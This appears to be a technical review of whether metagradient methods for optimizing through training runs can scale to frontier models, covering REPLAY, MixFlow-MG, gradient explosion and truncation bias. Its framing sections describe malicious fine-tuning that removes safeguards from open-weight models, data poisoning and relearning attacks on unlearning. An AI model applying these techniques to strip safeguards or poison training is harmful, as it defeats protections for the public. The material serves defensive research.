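# Can bilevel optimization through training runs scale to frontier models for safety purposes?

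## What it means to optimize through a training run, and why safety work asks for it

In bilevel optimization, one optimization problem is nested inside another. The outer problem is to choose a setting, and the inner problem must be solved under that setting before anyone can tell whether the choice was good. In machine learning, the inner problem is usually training a model. A common example is hyperparameter tuning, which *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes as choosing regularization, data processing or training controls based on how well the model performs after training with them.

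In several AI safety proposals, a developer would choose a model's weights or training data based on how the model will turn out after further training, sometimes carried out by an adversary. Whether this can work for frontier models, the largest and most capable of their time, depends on how much compute it takes to calculate how choices made before a training run affect its outcome, and on whether the result is useful.

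### Training as a chain of updates

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Each training step takes a batch of examples, computes the loss (a number for how badly the network does on them), finds the gradient (the direction in which the loss rises fastest) and moves the weights slightly in the opposite direction. The learning rate sets how far they move. Many optimizers also keep running averages. Adam, a common one, keeps two for each weight, one of past gradients and one of their squares. The weights and these averages together form the *optimizer state*, which is everything needed to resume training at a given step.

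Write $x_t$ for the optimizer state after $t$ steps, $u_t$ for the update rule, and $z$ for whatever the developer wants to choose. In the spirit of the notation that Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, use, the nested problem is

$$\min_z \; \Phi\big(x_T(z)\big) \quad \text{where} \quad x_{t+1} = u_t(x_t, z), \quad t = 0, \dots, T-1.$$

The *inner loop* is the run of $T$ updates on the right. The *outer loop* is the minimization on the left, which adjusts the *metaparameter* $z$. The metaparameter can be learning rates, a weight for each training example, or the starting weights $x_0$. The outer measure $\Phi$ is a score of the trained model, such as its test error or the share of harmful requests it answers. The *horizon* $T$ is the number of inner steps that the outer loop takes into account. The *metagradient*, which some papers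 call the hypergradient, is the gradient of $\Phi(x_T(z))$ with respect to $z$.

*Truncated Back-propagation for Bilevel Optimization* (Shaban, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) makes the training algorithm part of the problem, so the outer loop scores whatever weights the algorithm returns. Textbooks often define the inner problem by its exact minimum instead. The paper's definition is better for safety purposes because an attacker stops fine-tuning when the model does what he wants, whether or not the gradient has reached zero.

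For two or three hyperparameters nobody needs a metagradient, since trying a grid of values will do. But a pool of $n$ candidate examples yields $2^n$ possible training sets, and a model's starting weights number in the billions. The metagradient gives a direction for all of those coordinates at once, and there are several ways to get it or something like it:

- *Unrolling* treats the $T$ updates as one long computation and differentiates through all of it.
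- *Truncation* differentiates through only the last few steps, or makes do with a short inner run.
- A *first-order approximation*, also called a straight-through estimate, treats the change made by the inner loop as a constant that does not depend on the starting weights.
- *Implicit differentiation* uses the condition that holds where training has converged and never retraces the steps.
- *Evolution strategies* do without backpropagation: they score randomly perturbed copies and estimate a gradient from the scores.

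Even an exact metagradient can be useless, because how useful it is depends on *metasmoothness*, or how steadily the trained model changes as $z$ changes. Engstrom and colleagues found that standard training routines often produce infinite metagradients.

### Three safety problems of this form

**Tamper resistance** is how well a safeguard survives changes to the weights made after release. It matters for open-weight models because anyone can download the weights and modify them arbitrarily, which O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) call the defining difficulty of such models in *Deep Ignorance*. Ordinary safety training is easy to undo. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) cites a result in which fine-tuning on ten malicious examples was enough to get harmful answers out of a model. In the bilevel problem, the outer loop adjusts the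 weights that the developer will release, and the inner run is an attacker's fine-tuning, which starts from those weights. The same paper states the goal as minimizing the rate of successful harmful requests after the attack while the released model keeps a set level of usefulness. Without that condition, overwriting the weights with noise would solve the problem, as Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, which introduced the TAR defense.

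After the attacker's training run, the developer can want the model either to still refuse or to have lost its general abilities, which would also make it useless to the attacker. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) shows that one formula covers both goals by adding a penalty, evaluated on the weights after a simulated attack, to the usual alignment loss. The paper also stresses that the defender commits before release, and the attacker then picks the data, the optimizer and how long to train. So the horizon in the defender's formula, which is the length of the simulated attack, is only a guess at how long the attacker will train.

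**Unlearning verification.** Unlearning removes chosen data, or a body of knowledge, from a model that has already learned it. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (Xue, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "exact unlearning" for the strict standard, which requires a model indistinguishable from one trained from scratch on the remaining data. Approximate unlearning requires only that the two models be close in weights or behavior. A verifier could check either kind by comparing against a retrained model, but unlearning is meant to avoid the expense of retraining.

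A metagradient can predict the retrained model's outputs without retraining. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) gives each training example a weight, where 1 means the example counts as normal and 0 means it is left out. The metagradient of a model output with respect to these weights is what statisticians call the influence function, and extrapolating linearly from it predicts how leaving out any set of examples would change that output. Here the metaparameter is the data removed, and the inner run is the original training. The method computes the gradient that an outer search would use, but there is no search unless the verifier also wants to find which examples to remove.

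A second way to verify unlearning uses a *relearning test* as the inner run, fine-tuning the unlearned model to see how quickly the removed knowledge returns. *Downgrade to Upgrade* (2025) uses a fixed number of steps, for example 100. A weak relearning run makes the unlearning method look better than it is, so a careful verifier looks for the strongest one. The outer loop then adjusts the run's data and settings to bring back as much knowledge as possible. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) gives a reason to want the strongest run, because it proposes using attacks on the weights to assess risks before deployment.

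Any model can learn material it has never seen, so recovery alone doesn't prove that a residue remained. *Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026), which studies classifiers, compares recovery against a matched control model retrained without the class in question. Recovery counts as evidence of a residue only if it exceeds the control's. This comparison ties the relearning test back to the strict definition, but it again requires the compute to retrain a model.

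**Adversarial training against training-time attacks.** In ordinary adversarial training, the adversary perturbs an input, such as an image's pixels, and the developer trains the model to handle the worst perturbation. This is also a nested problem, but the weights stay fixed while the adversary searches for a perturbation, so no training run is nested inside it. Data poisoning is different because it does harm only through training. *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression* (2026) studies about the simplest version. An attacker adds points to a training set, choosing their features but not their labels, which are fixed in advance. The victim unknowingly trains on the mixture, and the attacker wants the resulting classifier to perform as badly as possible on the clean data.

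The attack is thus already bilevel, and a defense adds another layer. In *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)*, Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2021) write the problem as a game. The attacker picks poison to push a chosen target toward a false label, and the defender picks changes to the data to prevent it. Both have to account for the training run that follows, and the defender, who does not know the target, has to sample stand-ins for it. Geiping and colleagues approximate the solution by crafting fresh poison for each small batch against the current model, with 5 attack iterations where the original attack took 250.

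The outer loop can adjust the weights instead of the data, so that later training on hostile data does little damage. This is close to tamper resistance, except that whoever runs the training is honest and has been tricked into using the hostile data.

### Fine-tuning runs and pretraining runs

When someone asks whether these methods scale, they may have either of two inner runs in mind, and the gap between them is enormous.

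A fine-tuning attack lasts hundreds or thousands of steps. Tamirisa and colleagues give 500 steps as an example of how long an attacker might train. They exclude attackers who could pay for a significant fraction of pretraining, since those attackers could train their own model without safeguards. O'Brien and colleagues report that earlier safeguards consistently failed within several hundred steps or fewer, and they tested their own models against attacks of up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one).

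Pretraining, the first stage in which a model learns from trillions of tokens, is much longer. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) lists 3.5 million steps for a model with 8 billion weights and 2 million for one with 32 billion. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model with 1.6 trillion weights trained on 33 trillion tokens in batches of at most 94.4 million, which implies at least 350,000 steps. The biggest model took the fewest steps because its batches were so large, so step count alone is a poor measure of a run's size. The DeepSeek run has about 35 times as many steps as the longest attack that O'Brien and colleagues tried, but 110,000 times as many tokens.

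Tamper resistance and relearning tests need a gradient through a run of fine-tuning length. For a frontier model, that run is short, but the optimizer state is still huge, and an outer loop has to repeat the whole computation at each of its steps. Predicting the effect of removing pretraining data means going back through pretraining, at least to the point where the data came in. For poisoning, the length of the run depends on whether the hostile data enters in a web scrape or in a small fine-tuning set. Engstrom and colleagues say their algorithm can compute exact metagradients for models with billions of weights over thousands of steps. That is enough steps for many fine-tuning attacks, but not for these pretraining runs.

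### An example with one weight

The length of the inner run affects more than cost. It also changes what there is to find, and a model with a single weight $w$ is enough to see how. Let the inner loss be $h(w - z)^2/2$, a parabola with its lowest point at $z$ and curvature $h$. Its gradient is $h(w - z)$, so a step of size $s$ gives

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - sh(w_t - z) = (1 - sh)\,w_t + sh\,z.$$

Each step covers a fraction $sh$ of the remaining distance to $z$. After $T$ steps from a starting weight $w_0$,

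$$w_T = (1 - sh)^T\, w_0 + \left[1 - (1 - sh)^T\right] z,$$

and the two derivatives can be read straight off:

$$\frac{\partial w_T}{\partial z} = 1 - (1 - sh)^T, \qquad \frac{\partial w_T}{\partial w_0} = (1 - sh)^T.$$

With $sh = 0.01$ they come to:

| Steps $T$ | Derivative with respect to $z$ | Derivative with respect to $w_0$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.096 | 0.904 |
| 100 | 0.634 | 0.366 |
| 500 | 0.993 | 0.007 |
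| 1,000 | 0.99996 | 0.00004 |

The influences of the starting weight and the target $z$ on the current weight always add up to 1. The starting weight enters the computation once, and every later step multiplies its influence by $1 - sh$. The target is part of the loss, so it enters again at each step and gains the influence that the starting weight loses. *Understanding the Curse of Unrolling* (Mehmood, Knoll and Ochs, 2026) gives the general rule that the new derivative equals $B$ times the old one plus $C$, where $B$ is the dependence of the new state on the old state and $C$ is its direct dependence on the metaparameter. Here $B = 1 - sh$ in both cases, while $C$ is $sh$ for the target and zero for the starting weight.

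Mehmood and colleagues prove that derivatives computed this way converge to the correct values when every inner step brings different states closer together. They also show that the error can grow before it shrinks, although for the parabola it shrinks from the first step.

Training data is like $z$, because it shapes the loss at every step that uses it, while released weights are like $w_0$. Of the three safety uses, tamper resistance is therefore the one that depends on the derivative that shrinks toward zero as training continues. Rajeswaran, Finn and colleagues (2019) had the same problem in *Meta-Learning with Implicit Gradients*, where they wanted starting weights from which a model adapts quickly to new tasks. They found that the dependence on the starting weights "shrinks and vanishes" as inner steps accumulate, so they added a penalty to the inner loss for moving away from those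 weights. On the parabola, a penalty of strength $\lambda$ keeps the derivative at $\lambda/(h + \lambda)$ however long training lasts. The penalty works because it makes the starting weights affect the loss at every step, as $z$ does, but an attacker has no reason to include it.

Tamper resistance may still be possible, because a real network, unlike the parabola, has many directions, each with its own curvature. Where the attacker's loss is flat, $h$ is zero and the starting weight keeps its full influence throughout training. Where the loss curves downward, $h$ is negative and the influence grows. With $sh = -0.01$, it grows by a factor of about 21,000 after 1,000 steps, which is one way a metagradient can blow up. The released weights also determine which slopes the attacker meets, so a defender can search for a starting point where the useful directions are nearly flat. If $sh$ falls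 from 0.01 to 0.0001, 500 steps of fine-tuning leave 95% of the starting weight's influence in place instead of less than 1%. But $h$ appears in these formulas only multiplied by $s$, which the attacker chooses, so a step size a hundred times larger cancels the defender's gain unless steeper directions make training unstable.

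## Theory: the memory and compute needed for an exact gradient through training

Unlike the one-weight parabola, a neural network has no formula for its derivative, so a program has to build the derivative from the individual training steps. The result is exact up to rounding as long as every step is differentiable. But the program needs the optimizer states in reverse order, and ordinary training overwrites each state with the next.

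### The backward recursion

As in the rule from Mehmood and colleagues, let $B_t$ be the dependence of the state $x_{t+1}$ on the state before it, and $C_t$ its direct dependence on the metaparameter $z$. Write $a_t$ for the gradient of the final score $\Phi(x_T)$ with respect to $x_t$, that is, how much the score would change if the state at step $t$ had been slightly different and training had then gone on as before. At the end of training, $a_T$ is just the gradient of the score. The chain rule gives the rest:

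$$a_t = a_{t+1} B_t, \qquad \frac{d\Phi}{dz} = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} a_{t+1} C_t.$$

The program trains to the end, computes $a_T$ and then works backward through the training steps. At each step it adds $a_{t+1}C_t$ to a running total and multiplies $a_{t+1}$ by $B_t$ to get $a_t$. This is ordinary backpropagation, or reverse-mode differentiation, with training steps in place of network layers. When $z$ is the starting weights, every $C_t$ is zero and the metagradient is the part of $a_0$ that corresponds to the weights. On the parabola, $B_t$ is always $1 - sh$, so the recursion recovers $(1-sh)^T$.

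When $z$ is a set of weights on training examples, raising an example's weight under plain gradient descent adds more of its gradient to the step, so its term in the sum is $-s$ times the dot product of $a_{t+1}$ with that gradient. An example matters if it moves the model's parameters in a direction that still affects the score at the end of training. The total over all steps is the influence function, which Ilyas and Engstrom compute exactly and earlier large-scale methods approximated.

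Each backward step needs second derivatives. The update $w_{t+1} = w_t - s\nabla L(w_t)$ already contains a gradient of the training loss $L$, so differentiating it gives

$$B_t = I - sH_t,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $H_t$ is the Hessian, the table of all second derivatives of the loss. This is the many-weight version of $1 - sh$. For a billion weights the Hessian has $10^{18}$ entries, and no computer could hold it. But the recursion only needs the product $a_{t+1}H_t$, which is a single vector. Maclaurin, Duvenaud and Adams (2015), in *Gradient-based Hyperparameter Optimization through Reversible Learning*, get it with a known trick: take the dot product of the gradient with a fixed vector, then differentiate that one number. This costs a small multiple of an ordinary gradient, so the time for the backward walk grows with $T$ no faster than the time for training does.

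Memory is a harder problem than compute. Standard automatic differentiation software stores the intermediate results of every operation. Engstrom and colleagues say that doing this for a whole training run would take terabytes, even for a toy network that classifies handwritten digits. A better program stores only the optimizer states and recomputes the operations within each step when it differentiates that step. According to Kemaev, Calian and colleagues (2025) in *Scalable Meta-Learning via Mixed-Mode Differentiation*, this reduces the memory needed for $T$ steps from $T(|A| + |x|)$ to $|A| + T|x|$, where $|A|$ is the memory for one step's activations (the intermediate values) and $|x|$ is the memory for one optimizer state. The saving is large because the activations usually take much more memory than the state.

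The second term still grows with the number of steps. With Adam, the training state of a billion-weight model is three billion numbers, or 12 gigabytes at four bytes each. Storing the state for every step takes 6 terabytes for a 500-step fine-tuning attack and 120 terabytes for a 10,000-step attack.

### Running training backward, or differentiating forward

If a program could undo training steps, it would not have to store any states. Plain gradient descent offers no easy way to do this, since undoing a step takes the gradient at the earlier weights, which are the unknown. Momentum helps, because the optimizer then keeps a velocity $v$ that records the last move:

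$$v_{t+1} = \gamma v_t - (1-\gamma)\, g_t, \qquad w_{t+1} = w_t + s\,v_{t+1}.$$

Here $g_t$ is the gradient at $w_t$, and $\gamma$ is a number below 1, often 0.9. Subtracting $s\,v_{t+1}$ from $w_{t+1}$ recovers $w_t$. The program can then compute $g_t$ and solve for $v_t = [v_{t+1} + (1-\gamma)g_t]/\gamma$.

This retraces the whole run in exact arithmetic, but Maclaurin and colleagues write that it "fails utterly" with a computer's finite precision. Multiplying by $\gamma$ drops the last digits of the velocity, and dividing by $\gamma$ on the way back magnifies the error. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a hundred steps magnify it about 38,000 times. Better rounding would not fix this, because training is supposed to bring many different starting points to about the same end point, which then holds too little information to recover the starting point.

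Maclaurin and colleagues store the digits that each multiplication drops. At $\gamma = 0.9$, this takes an average of 0.15 bits per weight per step, about 200 times less than storing a full 32-bit number. A 1,000-step run then needs only 152 extra bits per weight, about as much as five 32-bit numbers. But the buffer grows in proportion to the length of the run, so a million steps would need 152,000 bits per weight. Engstrom and colleagues did not use the method because many optimizers are not reversible and because of the precision problems.

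Another way to avoid storing states is to compute the derivative while training runs. *Forward and Reverse Gradient-Based Hyperparameter Optimization* (Franceschi, Donini and colleagues, 2017) applies the rule "$B$ times the old derivative plus $C$" from the first step to the last. The program can discard each state after using it. It also has a metagradient at every step, so the outer loop can adjust the metaparameters before training ends.

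This derivative has a separate column for every metaparameter, and computing each column takes about as much compute as another training run. Two columns, for a learning rate and a momentum setting, add only about two runs' worth of compute. A verifier who wants the best learning rate for a relearning test could therefore use forward mode. A developer who wants a gradient with respect to a billion released weights would need the compute of about a billion extra runs. Reverse mode avoids this because $a_t$ is always the size of one optimizer state, however many metaparameters there are.

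### REPLAY: recomputing states from checkpoints

Checkpointing uses extra compute to reduce memory use. The program saves only some of the training states and, when it needs another, retrains from the nearest earlier saved one. For a run of 10,000 steps, it can save every hundredth state, then work backward, recomputing the missing states one gap at a time. This requires holding about 200 states at once and doing roughly one extra training run. In 2015, Maclaurin and colleagues thought checkpointing would take too much memory for large networks trained for thousands of steps.

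REPLAY, the algorithm of Engstrom and colleagues, saves much more memory by placing checkpoints inside the gaps as well. The idea of trading storage for recomputation is decades old, but they know of no earlier use of this version of it for metagradients. It works as follows, for a number $k$ that the user chooses:

1. Fix everything random about training, such as the order of the data, so that repeating a step gives the same state again.
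2. Train from start to finish, saving only the state at the start of each of $k$ equal segments. Compute $a_T$ from the final state.
3. Go to the last segment, retrain from its saved start, and save the starts of $k$ smaller segments inside it. Keep subdividing the last piece until the saved states are consecutive.
4. Carry out the backward recursion through those states, delete them, and do the same with the piece before.

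The saved states form a tree in which every node has $k$ children, and the lowest level lists all the states in order. REPLAY visits that level from right to left and builds each branch only when it reaches it. The tree has about $\log_k T$ levels, and for each level REPLAY holds at most $k$ states and repeats at most one full run of training. It therefore stores on the order of $k\log_k T$ states and does a total of $1 + \log_k T$ training runs.

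With $T = 8$ and $k = 2$, the whole procedure fits in a table:

| Training steps run | States held | Gradients computed |
|---|---|---|
| $x_0$ to $x_8$ (8 steps) | $x_0, x_4$, and $x_8$ briefly | $a_8$ |
| $x_4$ to $x_6$ (2 steps) | $x_0, x_4, x_6$ | none |
| $x_6$ to $x_7$ (1 step) | $x_0, x_4, x_6, x_7$ | $a_7$, $a_6$ |
| $x_4$ to $x_5$ (1 step) | $x_0, x_4, x_5$ | $a_5$, $a_4$ |
| $x_0$ to $x_2$ (2 steps) | $x_0, x_2$ | none |
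| $x_2$ to $x_3$ (1 step) | $x_0, x_2, x_3$ | $a_3$, $a_2$ |
| $x_0$ to $x_1$ (1 step) | $x_0, x_1$ | $a_1$, $a_0$ |

The program holds at most four states at once, compared with the formula's upper limit of six. It runs 16 training steps, compared with a limit of four full runs, or 32 steps. The formula's limits are higher than needed because the first run already does the top level's work and each later replay stops halfway through its segment.

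This method is hardly worth using for eight steps. For 10,000 steps, $k = 10$ means storing about 40 states and doing at most five runs, and $k = 100$ means about 200 states and at most three runs. With $k = 10$, the billion-weight model that needed 120 terabytes needs about half a terabyte. The backward steps are additional, and each takes a small multiple of the compute of a training step. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) describes REPLAY's compute as comparable to that of training itself, but "comparable" here must mean several times as much. An outer loop has to repeat the whole computation for every update of the metaparameters.

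### MixFlow-MG: less memory within each step

REPLAY reduces the number of stored states but not the other term, $|A|$, which is the memory needed to differentiate a single step. Kemaev and colleagues at Google DeepMind aim to reduce that term with a method called MixFlow-MG.

The order of differentiation affects memory use. Reverse mode has to store a calculation's intermediate values so that it can go back through them. Forward mode pushes a small change through the calculation as it runs, so it doesn't need to store them. A training step already contains one reverse pass, which computes the gradient. By default, software differentiates the step with a second reverse pass, so it has to store the intermediate values of the first.

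But the Hessian is symmetric, so $a_{t+1}H_t$ contains the same numbers as $H_t a_{t+1}^\top$. The program can therefore push the vector forward through the gradient calculation and get the same answer without that storage. This change takes a few lines of code, and in a transformer it stops the working memory from growing with the number of layers.

In the best cases, Kemaev and colleagues cut memory use by a factor of more than 10 and time by 25%. They tested language models of 57 to 306 million weights, with inner runs of two, four or eight steps. The metaparameters were learning rates, starting weights or a network that weighted the training data. Memory use fell by around 75% in 80% of the configurations, and the median saving in time was 12%.

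Those memory figures count only the working memory that a step uses and then frees, not the stored optimizer states. In a separate series of models of up to 16 billion weights, with two inner steps, working memory fell 10-fold on GPUs and about 25-fold on TPUs (Google's AI chips), but total peak memory fell only four- to sixfold. For models of about a billion weights or more, the standard program would have needed over ten times the available memory, so the comparison at those sizes is with a program that could not have been run.

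On GPUs the method also depends on saving each inner gradient so that the backward pass does not have to recompute it. For a model with 489 million weights, the standard program needed 180 gigabytes of memory. It needed 182 with saved gradients alone, 175 with the new order of differentiation alone, and 55 with both.

MixFlow-MG's saving applies to each step separately, so it should carry over to a 500-step attack. In a run that long, the stored states would take up most of the memory, which MixFlow-MG doesn't address. It can be combined with methods that do, such as logarithmic checkpointing like REPLAY's and spreading the states over many chips.

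### When the exact gradient explodes

None of this changes the value of the metagradient. It contains the product of all the $B_t$, and a long product tends to become either very large or very small. On the parabola with $sh = -0.01$, 1,000 steps multiply the influence of the starting weight by about 21,000, and roughly 8,900 steps take it past the largest number that the standard 32-bit format can hold. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) reports this kind of overflow when a program carries the running gradient back through a full training run. Storing the gradient's scale separately could avoid the overflow, but the gradient would still be enormous.

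Metz, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Gradients are Not All You Need*, trace the problem to the eigenvalues of the matrices $B_t$. Each eigenvalue is the factor by which a step stretches or shrinks differences along a particular direction. If the largest are typically above 1, small differences grow exponentially and the system can be chaotic. In a simulated walking robot, they found many eigenvalues above 1 and exploding gradients. When they made the controller's initial weights 100 times smaller, the eigenvalues moved close to 1 and the gradients stopped exploding. *Differentiability in Unrolled Training of Neural Physics Simulators on Transient Dynamics* (2024) likewise finds that full gradients explode over long runs of chaotic physics simulators.

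Metz and colleagues also tested a training run. The metaparameters were the weights of a small network used as the optimizer, and the inner run trained another small network on one fixed batch of handwritten digits. For short runs, the inner network's loss, averaged over the whole run, varied smoothly with the metaparameters. For longer runs it became jagged in places, although nothing in the run was random. Where the loss is jagged, the gradient is correct at each point but describes the surface only over a distance too small for a useful outer-loop step. The variance of the metagradient grew exponentially with run length at some settings and only modestly at others. Metz and colleagues plotted the loss along a direction they chose from ten candidates because it showed the instability well, and many random directions looked flat. The experiment is therefore evidence that training runs can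 behave this way, but not that they usually do.

Whether metagradients stay informative depends heavily on the learning rate. Maclaurin and colleagues saw them become uninformative after only 50 inner steps when the rate was high. *Gradient Descent with Large Step Sizes* (2025) trained a three-layer image classifier at many step sizes $s$. Up to a certain step size, the final curvature varied smoothly with $s$. Beyond it, tiny changes in $s$ could move the final curvature to almost any value below $2/s$. *Scalar Representations of Neural Network Training Dynamics* (2026) also reports a range of learning rates at which neighboring runs separate exponentially. This complicates tamper resistance, because the attacker chooses the learning rate.

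Upward curvature can cause growth too. If $sh$ exceeds 2, the factor $1 - sh$ is below $-1$, and differences flip sign and grow at every step. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, measured curvatures 5% to 14% above the threshold of $2/s$ in a small transformer. If the curvature stayed 5% above the threshold in the same direction, the gradient would grow tenfold every 24 steps. But the directions of highest curvature changed places at every step, and training did not diverge, so the growth should compound more slowly than the one-weight formula implies.

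In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) give more reason to doubt that the constant-curvature formula is a good guide to real networks. They copied a network during training, perturbed the copy slightly and trained both on identical data in identical order. At the very start of training, changing a single weight was enough to make an image classifier reach a distinctly different solution. After 0.5% of training, such small changes had a much weaker effect, and the distance between the two networks did not show the exponential growth that the formula predicts.

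Pretrained networks were orders of magnitude more stable than randomly initialized ones. This is encouraging for simulated fine-tuning attacks, which start from pretrained weights, but for some language models longer pretraining made fine-tuning less stable. In the image experiments, the final distance was also nearly the same whatever the size of the perturbation, whereas a useful metagradient predicts an effect proportional to that size.

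The gradient is also exact only for one run, with one random seed and one data order. *MathaMAGICal* notes that a ranking of which data mattered may not hold for another seed. A defender does not know the attacker's seed, so they would want to average the gradient over many possible attacks. Averaging $N$ gradients reduces the noise only by a factor of $\sqrt{N}$, and Metz and colleagues point out that this is hopeless when the gradients grow exponentially.

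Some infinite metagradients have a simpler cause and are easy to fix. Adam divides by the square root of its running average of squared gradients, and the derivative of a square root at zero is infinite. A weight that has received no gradient so far can therefore produce an infinite metagradient in a single step. Engstrom and colleagues prevent this by adding a small constant under the root. More generally, they choose the training recipe by its metasmoothness, which they measure by training three times with the metaparameters at evenly spaced points along a line and checking whether the trained weights keep moving in the same direction from one point to the next. Widening a small image classifier, moving its normalization layers and scaling down its outputs all increased metasmoothness, with a small loss of accuracy.

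This remedy suits a developer's own training run better than a simulation of someone else's. Metz and colleagues note that replacing a chaotic system with a calmer one is fine when any good model will do, but introduces bias in physics, where the aim is to simulate the real system. A developer who wants to trace a model's behavior to its training data can choose a smooth recipe before training begins. A developer who simulates an attacker faces the same bias as the physicist, because smoothing the simulation gives a usable gradient for an attack that the real attacker may never run.

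## Theory and small experiments: the bias from truncation and first-order shortcuts

An exact metagradient takes several training runs' worth of compute and can explode over a long run, so developers often use an approximation. Three common approximations are easy to confuse because each leaves out part of the inner run, but they leave out different parts and go wrong in different ways.

### Three shortcuts and what each leaves out

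*Truncated backpropagation* trains for all $T$ steps but walks back through only the last $K$ of them:

$$\frac{d\Phi}{dz} \approx \sum_{t=T-K}^{T-1} a_{t+1} C_t.$$

This discards $z$'s effect on the earlier steps, but the program has to store only $K$ optimizer states. For a billion-weight model trained with Adam, ten states take 120 gigabytes, compared with 6 terabytes for a full 500 steps.

A *short inner run* stops the training itself after $K$ steps and differentiates through all of them. This gives the exact gradient of $\Phi(x_K(z))$, which is a different score from $\Phi(x_T(z))$ because it ignores everything that would have happened after step $K$.

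The *first-order approximation* trains for all $T$ steps and differentiates through none. It applies when the metaparameter is the starting weights $w_0$. Under plain gradient descent, the exact metagradient is the gradient of the final score times the product of all the matrices $B_t$, and the approximation replaces that product with the identity matrix:

$$\frac{d\Phi}{dw_0} = \nabla\Phi(w_T)\,B_{T-1}\cdots B_0 \;\approx\; \nabla\Phi(w_T).$$

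*Task Vector Descent* (2026) describes a first-order shortcut that computes a gradient "at the final adapted parameters". The outer loop then applies that gradient to the starting weights as if the two sets of weights were the same. This ignores how changing the starting weights would have changed the later updates. The shortcut needs no stored states or second derivatives.

On the one-weight parabola with $sh = 0.01$, $T = 1{,}000$ and $K = 10$, the methods give these derivatives of the trained weight:

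| Method | With respect to $z$ | With respect to $w_0$ |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.99996 | 0.00004 |
| Last 10 steps of the full run | 0.096 | 0 |
| Short run of 10 steps | 0.096 | 0.904 |
| First-order | not used | 1 |

Truncation and the short run give the same estimate of how $z$ affects the weight, but they can push $z$ in opposite directions because they measure the outer score's slope at different weights. Suppose the weight starts at 0, the outer score is $(w-1)^2/2$, and $z$ is currently 2. After 1,000 steps the weight is at 2 and the slope is $+1$, so truncation correctly lowers $z$, although its gradient is only a tenth of the true size. After 10 steps the weight has reached only 0.19 and the slope is $-0.81$, so the short run raises $z$. It continues to do so until 10 steps are enough to bring the weight to 1, which takes a $z$ of about 10.5, and a full run with that $z$ would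 end with the weight at 10.5.

### When the last few steps are enough

The bias from truncation depends on how quickly the influence of earlier weights on the final weights fades during training. On the parabola, the last $K$ steps contribute $1-(1-sh)^K$ to the derivative with respect to $z$. Ten steps capture 99.9% of the true value when $sh = 0.5$, but only about 10% when $sh = 0.01$, where capturing 99% takes 459 steps.

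Shaban and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the inner loss curves upward everywhere with curvature at least $\alpha$, the error in the metagradient is at most

$$\frac{(1-s\alpha)^K}{s\alpha}\;M\,\lVert\nabla\Phi\rVert,$$

where $M$ bounds the direct effect of the metaparameter on any discarded step. On the parabola the factor in front of the score's gradient comes to $(1-sh)^K$, which is almost exactly the true error in a long run.

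A neural network's loss doesn't curve upward everywhere. Shaban and colleagues' second bound requires upward curvature only around the last steps, but it contains an extra factor of $2^{T-K+1}$. For a 100-step run with $K = 10$, that factor exceeds $10^{27}$. The true error may be far smaller, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

A gradient that is much too small can still be useful, as in the example where truncation lowered $z$ correctly. In a model with many directions, truncation shrinks the gradient's components along flat directions more than those along steep ones, which changes the gradient's direction. But if every direction is a parabola with its own target, each component keeps its sign and the outer loop still moves downhill. Shaban and colleagues prove that even $K = 1$ can lead to an exact stationary point (where the metagradient is zero) under certain conditions. The inner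 loss must curve upward near the end of training, the run must be long enough and its steps small enough, and the problem must be deterministic. If the outer score also depends directly on the metaparameter, that part of the gradient must not strongly oppose the part that passes through training.

This last condition is a problem for a defender, who also wants the released model to stay useful and therefore scores the released weights directly. In the parabola example, adding a direct penalty of $(z-3)^2/2$ to the score $(w-1)^2/2$ makes $z = 2$ the best compromise after a long run. Ten-step truncation shrinks the pull toward 1 to about a tenth but leaves the pull toward 3 intact, so the optimization settles at $z = 2.83$. Shaban and colleagues prove that such problems exist for truncation in general, though in their own two-weight test the error fell quickly as $K$ increased.

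Their experiments are more encouraging than the theory, at least on small models. In one, a linear classifier learned to read handwritten digits from 5,000 examples, half of them with corrupted labels. The outer loop gave each example a weight. Differentiating through all 100 inner steps led to 88.3% test accuracy, the last five steps to 88.1%, and the last step alone to 87.5%. With five steps, the method found the corrupted labels as well as full backpropagation did, in about half the time. The truncated versions did not reach a point where the exact metagradient was zero. In a test on small color images, the one-step gradient sometimes pointed away from the exact one, but it led to 34.4% accuracy, compared with 34.7% for the exact gradient.

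Another experiment compares truncation with a short inner run on classifying handwritten characters from one example each. After 15,000 outer steps, running 50 inner steps and differentiating through only the last gave 97.7% accuracy, while running a single inner step gave 96.6%. The ranking is less clear when the methods are compared by time, because the short runs took about 25 minutes in total and truncation had reached only 95.6% after 33 minutes.

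The same experiment supports the theory's main assumption. The gradient's error fell exponentially with $K$ only when the inner loss included a penalty for moving away from a set point, and an attacker would leave that penalty out.

### Short-horizon bias

A more accurate gradient doesn't help when the inner run is too short. In *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization*, Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018) computed exact metagradients for learning rates and momentum settings, so any failure had to come from the short run.

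They start with a noisy version of the parabola in 1,000 dimensions. Each step has the correct curvature, but the lowest point is shifted at random, like the noise from training on small batches. In a single direction with curvature $h$, the learning rate that gives the lowest expected loss after the next step is

$$s = \frac{A}{h\,(A+\sigma^2)},$$

where $A$ is the expected squared distance from the true minimum and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the shifts. Take a steep direction with $h = 1$ that is already close to its minimum, with $A = \sigma^2/9$. Its best rate is 0.1. For a flat direction with $h = 0.01$ that still has far to go, the best rate is nearly 100.

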